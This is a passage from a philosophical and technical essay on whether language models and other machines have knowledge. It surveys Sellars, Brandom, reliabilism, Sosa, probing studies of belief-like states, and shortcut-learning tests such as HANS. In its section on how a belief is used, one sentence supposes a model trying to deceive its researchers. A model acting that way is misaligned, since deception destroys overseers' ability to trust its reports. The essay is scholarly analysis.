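Wilfrid Sellars, whose demand for reasons Dretske wanted to avoid, had rejected the thermometer model in 1956. He thought that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than only describing it. In *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, deVries and Coates give Sellars's two conditions for a remark such as "This is green" to express knowledge by observation. The remark must be a reliable symptom of something green, and the speaker must know that it is one.

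One objection is that she could learn this only by noticing that she had been right before, and noticing that would already be knowledge by observation. Sellars answered that she can now use her memories of those earlier occasions as evidence, even if at the time she was only giving a trained response.

Brandom develops this view in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* by imagining a parrot trained to say "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a person would. The parrot and the person both respond reliably to red things, but Brandom gives this little weight because a lump of iron also responds reliably, by rusting in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". A person who says "That's red" takes on a commitment that others can challenge and that she can draw conclusions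 from, whereas the parrot takes on no commitment. Brandom takes the same view of a thermometer whose needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees, since the thermometer doesn't understand what 70 degrees is.

A reliabilist can agree that the parrot doesn't know. Reliabilism is a theory of which true beliefs are knowledge, and the parrot presumably has no belief that anything is red. Goldman called it metaphorical to say that an automatic door "knows" you are coming, though he thought it tempting to say so because the door has a way of telling whether something is there. The parrot example is therefore relevant to what it takes to have a belief, but it doesn't show that someone with a reliable true belief needs anything more to know.

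Brandom is closer to the reliabilists than Sellars was on whether an observer must regard herself as reliable. He allows that a person may know something by observation without regarding herself as reliable, provided that someone else can vouch for her reliability. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, argues that Brandom gives up Sellars's condition because he mistakenly assumes that to justify a belief is always to present it as the conclusion of an inference. On that assumption, an observer who had to justify herself by her own reliability would have to reason, "I feel inclined to call this red, and I am usually right in this light, so it is red," which would be inference and not observation.

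McDowell replies that one piece of knowledge can support another without being a premise for it. If someone doubts my claim that a cloth is green, I can answer, "This is a good light for telling colours." This helps show that I am entitled to the claim, but I didn't infer the colour from the light. "I can tell a green thing when I see one" supports the claim in the same way. So Sellars can require observers to be aware of their own reliability without making seeing a kind of inference.

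The reply convincingly defends Sellars's consistency, but it gives a reliabilist little reason to accept the requirement, which McDowell himself relaxes for animals. He says that an animal fleeing from a predator is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger, and that we needn't refuse to call its awareness knowledge. But without language, the animal can't step back and ask whether the danger is a reason to run.

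### The clairvoyant, Truetemp and the chicken sexer

In a 1980 thought experiment by Laurence BonJour, a man called Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most readers feel that Norman doesn't know where the President is, because as far as he can tell the belief is only a hunch.

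Goldman answered in 1986 that Norman ought to have distrusted the hunch. If Norman really had an unusual power, he would probably have come across some sign of it by now, and a belief is not justified if the believer should have seen reason to doubt it. This answers the Norman case, but it brings back the question of how things look to the believer.

Mr. Truetemp, a character in a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, is harder to dismiss as irrational. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit but has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer concluded that Mr. Truetemp has correct information but lacks knowledge.

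One reply is that the ability has the wrong kind of origin. Goldman had already discussed this problem using the example of Sam, who has to tell Judy from her identical twin, Trudy. If Sam can do it regularly, he knows Judy when he sees her, even if he can't say what cues he uses. But suppose he always confused the twins until a blow to the head changed how he recognizes them. From then on, he takes a woman for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye, and that same day Judy happens to develop one. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that Sam knows which is which. Goldman also required the ability to have "an appropriate genesis", which he admitted was very vague. This requirement doesn't clearly exclude Truetemp, because his surgeon built the device to be accurate.

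A bolder reliabilist could say that Truetemp does know the temperature and that the story only sounds odd. If everyone were born with such an organ, we would surely say that people could feel how hot it was. A defender of Sellars can answer that everyone would then also know about the organ and trust it, whereas Truetemp does neither.

The example of the chicken sexer supports reliabilism, but it isn't a counterexample to Sellars. In the story philosophers tell, chicken sexers sort newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately but can't explain how. They think they go by sight but actually go by smell. Most people would say that they know which chicks are male. But a professional also knows that he is usually right, because he gets no complaints once the chicks have grown, so he meets Sellars's condition. A counterexample would need a trainee who sorts accurately but has had no results back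 and thinks she is guessing. It is much less clear that she knows, just as opinions differ about Albert and his quiz on English history.

Brandom accepts that people like the trainee can have knowledge, but he regards them as exceptions. He doubts that we can make sense of a community of believers who never had reasons to offer for anything. Zalabardo objects that believers may lack a justification because their reasons are bad, not only because they have none. Suppose I think my neighbour never touches alcohol, and so believe that she is drinking water. If she is in fact a heavy drinker, I have a reason for my belief, but it can't justify it. Similarly, the chicken sexer who says he can see the difference gives a false reason but still sorts the chicks correctly. So even if beliefs without reasons are rare, reliable beliefs without good reasons may be common.

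Everyone agrees that Norman knows where the President is once he has checked fifty of his hunches against the newspapers. The dispute over these stories is only about whether he knows before he checks.

### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa proposed in the 1980s that each side is describing a real kind of knowledge. Animal knowledge is a true belief that comes from the believer's own competence, as a good archer's shot hits the target through skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have some understanding of how she came to the belief and why such beliefs can be trusted. Truetemp may then have animal knowledge of the temperature, and he gains reflective knowledge when the surgeon tells him about the device.

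This explains why people feel inclined to answer both ways, but BonJour could object that it only relabels a reliable hunch as knowledge. Henry is right about the barn because his eyesight is good, so Sosa credits him with animal knowledge, whereas Goldman would deny that he knows.

The division between animal and reflective knowledge also leaves open how well the believer must understand her own reliability. If she must have reflective knowledge of it, she needs a further understanding of that knowledge, and Armstrong's regress returns. If animal knowledge of it is enough, reflective knowledge ultimately rests on reliability alone. Both kinds of knowledge require belief, so we can't use the division to determine whether a parrot or a machine has beliefs.

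### A device that can say what follows from "red"

Suppose an engineer connects a camera to a loudspeaker. In daylight, the device says "red" whenever it faces something red, and never otherwise. If you ask what follows from the thing being red, it replies that the thing is coloured and not green.

On Armstrong's account, whether the device knows that the thing is red depends on whether it has beliefs. If it does, it knows, because in daylight its belief guarantees that the thing is red. Its remarks about what follows from the thing's being red are at most evidence that it has a belief. For Goldman and Nozick, the surroundings matter too. In a shop where red lamps light most of the shelves, the device would call a white mug under those lamps red. So even when it faces a red mug under an ordinary lamp in that shop, it doesn't know that the mug is red, just as Henry doesn't know that he is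 looking at a barn.

Brandom would give more weight to the remarks, because the parrot could not make them. He would still ask whether the device itself is committed to them or only its engineer is. On McDowell's reading, Sellars also requires the device to be aware that it can tell colours in this light. Sosa could grant it animal knowledge without that awareness, if it has beliefs, but not reflective knowledge.

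The device's remarks could themselves be responses to a cue. The engineer might have stored a recording of "It is coloured and not green" to play whenever someone asks a question after the device has said "red". But people also learn by training to go from "red" to "coloured", and Brandom describes a person's grasp of a concept as a practical skill. A learned response to words can therefore be a real inference, provided it depends on what the words imply and not just on which phrases usually come with them.

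We can test this by varying the words and the inference separately, as with the child and the water. We can keep the inference but use unfamiliar words, by asking whether a crimson scarf may go into a box that is only for colourless things. Or we can keep the word and change what follows from it, by telling the device that for the next ten minutes "red" will mean "made of metal". We can also tell it that the lamp over the last mug was red, in which case it should withdraw "red" and "not white" but has no reason to withdraw "mug".

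A device could pass all these tests by storing an answer to each question. But if the questions combine 20 features, each present or absent, it would need to store more than a million answers. A device with far less storage that still answered correctly would have to compute the answers somehow, unless the wording of the questions revealed them.

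## Accounts of knowledge proposed for machines, and a survey of experts

Philosophers developed most theories of knowledge for people, and these theories are hard to apply to machines because it is unclear whether a machine has beliefs at all. Several philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed accounts that apply more directly to simple animals or to language models. Some of these accounts set stricter requirements for knowledge than others.

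### Information that guides action

In a *Journal of Neuroscience* article (January 2026), the philosopher L. A. Paul starts from an undemanding definition of knowledge, on which to know something is to have information and be able to use it to guide action. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, meets this definition, but the sphex wasp does not because its behaviour is too inflexible.

*A New, Better BET*, an article on theories of emotion, quotes the usual story about this wasp. She paralyses a cricket as food for her grubs, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. On one occasion this happened 40 times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

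The wasp used some information, since she found the cricket each time and brought it back. But she did not use the fact that she had just checked the burrow. So it may be better to ask whether an animal can use a particular piece of information flexibly than whether it knows things in general. The same goes for a language model, which might use a fact to answer one familiar question and be unable to use it for anything else.

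### Tacit knowledge of the capital of France

A model can answer "Paris" whenever someone asks for the capital of France, even though nobody has stored the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that such a model may have *tacit knowledge*, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies.

Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database that stores a sentence and looks it up has explicit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, however it arrives at them. Conforming is easy, because many rules can fit the same answers. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about slit and round pupils. W. V. Quine raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's view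 that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one grammar the one speakers follow if several fit everything they say.

Davies's answer, from 1990, was to look at what happens inside the system. He set three conditions.

The first, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs mean something. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" have meanings by the conventions of English. Inputs also fall into groups according to their meanings. "France's capital is" and "The city which is the capital of France is called" belong together because both are prompts for the same fact.

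Davies's main condition is causal systematicity. A single component must produce "Paris" for every input in the group, and must not also produce "Berlin" for Germany. A model that had memorised each wording separately would give the same answers but fail this condition. An experimenter can tell the two models apart by altering their components. If the model has a single shared component, one change to it will turn every "Paris" in the group into "Lyon", for example, and leave "Berlin" alone, whereas changing one link in the model that memorised spoils only one answer.

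Finally, the inputs in a group must share some property that sends them all to that component. Davies called this syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar. He thought neural networks could not meet this condition. A network's pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the rest of the network has no common property to respond to. He concluded that such networks had no tacit knowledge.

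Budding relaxes the third condition, requiring only that the network give similar lists of numbers to inputs with similar meanings. She credits this to the embedding layer, which first turns tokens into lists. But that layer ignores context, so later layers must give similar lists to "France's capital" and "the seat of the French government". The network must also keep some similar inputs distinct, since a question about Germany's capital is very like one about France's but needs a different answer.

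Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of an early language model, GPT-J, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to rewordings and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so Meng's team may not have located the component that matters.

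Even if a system meets all three of Davies's conditions, "knowledge" is an odd word for what it has. The conditions concern how a system produces its answers, and it can produce false answers in the same way. After a successful edit, for example, a model could meet all three for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which nobody can know because it is false. Budding mentions other doubts. Knowing the capital of France presumably requires the concept of a capital, which tacit knowledge may not require. People can also use a belief for many purposes, but may use a tacit rule of grammar only for forming sentences. She keeps the word because Davies and AI researchers use it, and leaves open whether models have knowledge in any stronger sense. In the terms used for Clever Hans, tacit knowledge is close to claim 3, that the system uses the state, but it also requires that one state serve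 for every wording.

### Four conditions for a state to be like a belief

Economists measure how strongly people believe something by paying them for good forecasts. Under one scheme, a person announces a probability *x* for a statement and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. People maximize their expected payment by announcing the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who thinks the statement is 70% likely can expect 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain.

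This won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, and they have no such access to a person's brain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore suggests looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. The paper gives four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

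The state should be accurate. To test this, researchers take settled statements that the model has had ample opportunity to learn, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and check whether a probe can tell from the state which are true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after reading most of the internet. They also want beliefs to explain why models do well, and true beliefs explain that better. But settled statements are also widely believed and easy to look up, so the state may represent either of those properties instead of truth. Truth probes that had done well on plain statements failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not".

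Coherence is the second condition. If the state gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial about 0.1, and it should not give "Paris is the capital of France and Proust was French" more than 0.9. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change its probability either. Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the probabilities that the Milky Way has an even or an odd number of stars should add up to 1. Coherence doesn't prove belief, though, because a state that marked what was true in some consistent work of fiction would also pass.

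The next condition, uniformity, requires the same way of reading the state to work for every subject. A researcher might train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about numbers. If it works for every subject, people could use it to find out what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. If a model instead kept track of truth differently for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of belief. They also expect more states to count as uniform as probes improve. Since building a better probe can't give a model a new belief, uniformity makes more sense as a condition on whether we can find out what the model believes than as a condition on belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein do call it pragmatic.

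The last condition is use. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella because it is raining, and researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. In general, though, it is hard to know what change to look for, because what a belief makes someone do depends on what they want. A model trying to deceive us would benefit from true beliefs as much as one trying to inform us.

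Accuracy and use correspond to two of the three conditions on representation that Millière and Buckner list. The third is a capacity for error. Herrmann and Levinstein think they don't need to add it as a separate condition, because a state that marks truth can mark a false sentence as true. But this assumes that the state marks truth. If it marks what people commonly say, then marking "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" is not an error, because people do commonly say it. This is the distality problem again, with common opinion as the nearer cue. Coherence and uniformity make it less likely that a state marks such a cue, but they can't rule out every one.

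None of the four conditions concerns luck, so they are conditions for belief rather than knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how steady a model's beliefs should be during a conversation.

### Five definitions, and what experts thought of them

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy, restated them for language models, and asked philosophers and computer scientists which they accepted. The first definition, from Crispin Sartwell, is that knowledge is simply true belief. Sartwell can say this without counting lucky guesses because he doesn't think that a guess is a belief. A belief, for him, has to belong to a system of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a formal condition that they call belief⁺. A system believes⁺ a proposition *p* if:

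1. it believes *p*;
2. it believes every proposition *q* that follows from *p*; and
3. it believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

The second clause is too strong. Anyone who believed⁺ the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of yet. The logical notation in their appendix is stricter still. On the standard reading, "if *p* then *q*" holds whenever *q* is true, so a system that believed⁺ anything would have to believe every truth. Sartwell made the much weaker claim that nobody could believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and have no related beliefs.

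Fierro and colleagues tested the third clause on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model did not know, in this sense, that platypuses are mammals.

That seems too strict. People say "mammals don't lay eggs" as they say "birds fly", while allowing for exceptions. When the researchers asked the same model to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that they belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. A zoologist who gave all these answers would still know about platypuses.

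The table gives the five definitions and the main results. Respondents read a fictional story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements of each definition from 1 to 5. "Agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | What it takes for a model to know *p* | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | *p* is true and the model believes⁺ it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
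| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a source in the training data | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | *p* is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
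| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model probably believes *p* and its relevant consequences, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The platypus answers pass the last of these tests because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. The "knowledge bank" is Fierro and colleagues' interpretation of Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is too basic to define in terms of belief or justification. They advise against using its loosest reading, under which a model would know whatever it wrote. The survey also left out the clause about consequences, so the 52% of computer scientists in the first row agreed with plain true belief, not belief⁺.

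Fierro and colleagues mistakenly credit the second definition, justified true belief, to Robert Nozick and describe Gettier as having challenged him. Justified true belief is a far older idea, and Nozick's own theory, which replaced justification with the tracking condition, appeared 18 years after Gettier's paper. The mistake doesn't affect the percentages, because people were rating statements about *Hamlet*. But it hides a gap in the list, which includes neither the tracking condition nor Goldman's view that a reliable process is enough.

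The sample was small and far from random. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts at other universities, and 105 people replied. Of these, 50.4% called themselves philosophers, 36.2% computer scientists, 2.3% both and 10.5% neither. That is about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. One computer scientist's answer changes that group's percentages by almost three points, so only large differences deserve much weight.

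The philosophers and computer scientists differed widely on some questions about language models. When asked whether the models of 2024 had knowledge, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of the computer scientists. Few in either group (22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists) said that nothing non-human could have knowledge, although that question covered animals too. The groups may have meant partly different things by knowledge when they answered about the models, since 44% of the computer scientists, against 33% of the philosophers, thought that knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans.

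Both groups liked the virtue definition, which is probably the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to show that a model's answer comes from aiming at the truth. They suggest looking for a difference inside the network between recalling a fact and guessing it.

### Two arguments against crediting models with mental states

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) put the burden of proof on the sceptics. They think people's habit of crediting chatbots with thoughts and beliefs is a sensible default until somebody gives a good reason to stop. They examine two popular reasons and find both too weak to settle the matter.

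One reason to doubt that a model has an ability is that its behaviour isn't robust. A student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the tutor's questions. Likewise, a model that has an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. When it fails one of them, the ability becomes a worse explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

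Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and still fail for some other reason. For instance, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. People also make strange mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Models have made a similar error with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models kept giving it even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash.

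Critics often suspect that a model's training data included the test questions. They then have to say how different a question must be to count as new, which is hard because people's success at reasoning tests also depends on familiar wording. They must also say which features of a human ability are essential to it. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and on some theories that discomfort is part of what a belief is, while on much looser theories even a chess computer has beliefs.

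These are good reasons not to treat one failure as decisive. But the argument, as Grzankowski and colleagues set it out, concludes only that we should be less confident, and their replies don't block that conclusion. Distraction would be a poor excuse for Clever Hans's failures to add, because the questioner's head movements explained both his successes and his failures. A failure is strong evidence when a cue predicts it. By that standard, the models' failure on the changed riddle counts against the idea that they were reasoning about the surgeon. Failure to count the letters in "strawberry" is evidence of little beyond how models split text into tokens.

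The other argument appeals to the source of the behaviour, either the model's training or its mechanism. According to some versions, we don't need mental states such as beliefs to explain a model's assertions if it only multiplies matrices and predicts the next token. According to others, the model's history rules out mental states. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models do not mean anything by their text, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

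An explanation of behavior can make beliefs unnecessary only if it competes with an explanation based on beliefs. A man's neurons explain why he reaches for his umbrella, and so does his belief that it is raining. Most people accept both explanations. Predicting the next token may even require logical reasoning. Continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small problem in logic, so a model could have learned logic by training on such text.

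When two explanations do compete, the simpler one is better only if it explains as much. "It predicts the next token" is consistent with any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one. The hypothesis that a model can infer what people believe at least predicts that it will do well on new problems about people's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for being right, yet people still get a good deal right.

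As for Bender's version, a model may have to represent what writers think to predict what they write, and post-training then rewards it for answers people prefer. Grzankowski and colleagues add that cognitive scientists still disagree about what any mental state requires, so nobody can confidently say that a model's history rules out its having one.

They concede that a model trained on many descriptions of feelings will describe feelings whether or not it has any, so in this case the training plausibly does compete with the mental explanation. The same seems true of a model's remarks about its own knowledge, which are weak evidence that it knows something because training text is also full of people writing "I know that". A model's ability to use a fact in a new situation is harder to explain away.

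They themselves think models may have lean versions of some mental states, including beliefs, though probably not conscious experience. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which believing *p* means having an internal state that has *p* as its content and plays the causal role of a belief. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness, so they call the lean state "F-belief", but they insist that it is still a real kind of mental state. A sceptic can accept all the evidence and still dispute the word "mental". F-belief is hard to establish because the state must be about the fact and not about some cue for it (claim 4), and nobody can determine that from a model's answers.

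### One model and the capital of Australia

Suppose a language model answers "Canberra" to fifty wordings of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A truth probe that works on many subjects classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and its denial as false. When researchers shift the internal state that the probe reads towards "false", the model starts telling people who want to visit the Australian parliament to go to Sydney. But if someone asks the unaltered model which Australian city, the nation's capital, hosted the 2000 Olympics, it replies, "Sydney, the capital of Australia," which is right about the host city but wrong about the capital.

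The model seems to know the capital by the definition Paul starts from, since it has the information and uses it for several purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein could call the state highly belief-like. Grzankowski and colleagues could credit the model with an F-belief and compare the Olympics answer to the mistake about Moses. Budding's account depends more on what happens inside the network. By that account, the model has tacit knowledge if one component produces all fifty answers, but the experiment with the parliament doesn't establish that one does.

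Fierro and colleagues' first definition gives the opposite verdict if the model believes what it wrote about Sydney, because that belief implies that Canberra is not the capital. The model probably does know that Canberra is the capital under the definition based on prediction, since most of what follows from its belief is correct. To apply the other two definitions that respondents favoured, we would have to find out whether the model's reasons for saying "Canberra" are good and whether it was aiming at the truth.

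Some of this disagreement is about facts. One factual question is whether the model's internal state still marks the claim as false when it writes "Sydney, the capital of Australia". If so, the model probably went along with the question, as people do with Moses, and never believed that Sydney was the capital. That would strengthen the case that it believes⁺ Canberra is. If the state marks the claim as true, the model holds two conflicting beliefs, or perhaps no settled belief. Researchers could also edit the network to see whether all fifty answers change together.

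Experiments could not settle other parts of the disagreement. If one component does produce all fifty answers, Budding would say that the model tacitly knows the capital. Someone who reserves "knowledge" for beliefs with reasons would say that it does not, though both would expect the same answer to the fifty-first wording. They would differ only about whether to use the word "knowledge". The choice of word still matters, because people who hear that a model knows something will assume that the claim is true and that the model didn't get it right by luck, and tacit knowledge guarantees neither.

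## Behavioural tests: what correct answers can and cannot show

Fifty correct answers about Canberra are more evidence than researchers had in 2019, when they first measured what language models know. They usually had a single one-word answer for each fact.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from databases such as Wikidata and wrote each one as a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each language model ranked about 21,000 words for the gap. By the paper's definition, a model knows where Dante was born if it fills the gap with "Florence". BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in hidden words, did best. When Petroni and colleagues rewrote ordinary questions as sentences with gaps, BERT's top ten words included the right answer 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system built to answer questions.

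### Rewording the question and asking what follows

This definition counts a lucky guess as knowledge. Jiang, Xu and colleagues noticed in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) that "French" was the right answer to more than half of the test's questions about people's native languages. A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0% on the main set of facts, compared with 31.1% for the smaller version of BERT.

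The definition can also miss knowledge. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT put Intel first, with a probability of about 0.35, and the right answer, Microsoft, second with 0.11. When the sentence said "created by" instead, Microsoft came first, because its probability stayed at 0.11 while Intel's fell to 0.10. Jiang and colleagues collected more wordings from Wikipedia and produced others by translating sentences into German and back. Combining the answers to several wordings raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 39.6%. They concluded that a single wording gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

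That would follow if none of the correct answers were guesses. But Jiang and colleagues chose and weighted their wordings using other facts of the same kinds. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this research, warns that such tuning can pick up which answers are common. A score can therefore include some guesses and still miss some knowledge.

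A paraphrase test uses many wordings of the same question to check that a correct answer doesn't depend on one phrase. It can't rule out guessing, since a model that gives "French" as everyone's native language will do so in every wording. The test also needs to include people with other native languages.

A consequence test asks about something that follows from the fact. For example, a model that knows birds can fly should not complete "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes a negation test like this and a second test that puts a misleading word first, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The second test used only questions that the larger BERT model had already answered correctly. According to the 2021 review, adding negations or irrelevant statements sharply reduced BERT's accuracy.

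BERT may have failed the negation test because it handled "not" badly rather than because it lacked the fact about birds. A consequence test always checks both knowledge of the fact and the ability to draw the inference. Passing one is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a single correct completion, but failing one is harder to interpret.

### Two shortcuts that ordinary tests missed

In shortcut learning, a system learns a cue that works on its training examples instead of the skill those examples were meant to teach. Ordinary test questions often don't reveal this, because they usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same cue.

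McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most such models learned from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of these pairs, the second sentence used only words from the first, and it followed from the first in all but 261. A model that answered "yes" whenever the second sentence used only words from the first would be right on about 89% of these pairs, without using any information about who did what to whom.

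McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS to detect this rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the first narrower version, a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly imply "The artist slept". The rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the rest.

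After training on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. On the pairs where the rules mislead, it scored 16% for matching words, 4% for runs of words and 16% for clauses, although guessing would have given 50%. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

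Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's score to 100% in every category. To see whether it had only memorised the new patterns, McCoy and colleagues retrained it with some kinds of sentence left out of the added pairs. It then scored 93% on one of the misleading kinds that had been left out. But when the added pairs included passive sentences only where the right answer was "no", BERT also labelled every passive sentence "no" where the right answer was "yes", so it had apparently replaced one cue with another.

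The second shortcut involves pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, an older type and a neural network, on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision (a summary score out of 100) of 80.45 for the older classifier and 81.60 for the neural network.

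Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. For the neural network, the horse and rider mattered most. For the older classifier, it was often the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, although researchers had used the collection for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network was almost unaffected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

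In these two tests, as with Clever Hans, the cue no longer matched the fact. But the neural network had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. To make pictures square, the researchers had filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a cue. The researchers missed this when they checked the pictures by hand, and found it only with an automatic search for groups of similar explanations.

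### Later models on tests of shortcuts

Later language models do much better on HANS, with some exceptions. The table shows accuracy on the misleading pairs only. The BERT figures come from McCoy and colleagues, and the others from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Matching words | Run of words | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
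| LLaMA 2 Chat 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 100% | 61.3% | 94.0% |

GPT-4 did not follow the word-matching rule. HANS had been public for years, so GPT-4's training text may have included some of its sentences, but that would not explain why the model did so much better on one kind of pair than on another.

Models can get answers right from less information than they should need. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. GPT-4o had scored 81.5% on the complete sentences, so it scored about 60% without the nouns, where guessing gives 33%. Some of the remaining advantage is legitimate, because a reader can tell that "The ___ slept" conflicts with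 "The ___ stayed awake". The rest may come from remembered test items or from cues in the remaining words, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these apart.

Models that answer questions about pictures have a similar problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but lowered their overall performance.

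### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a haiku accurately can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same assumption is safe for a model. They named the failure they looked for after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Their argument starts from why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that separates *f*\* from every mistaken interpretation that people actually hold, so a person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation.

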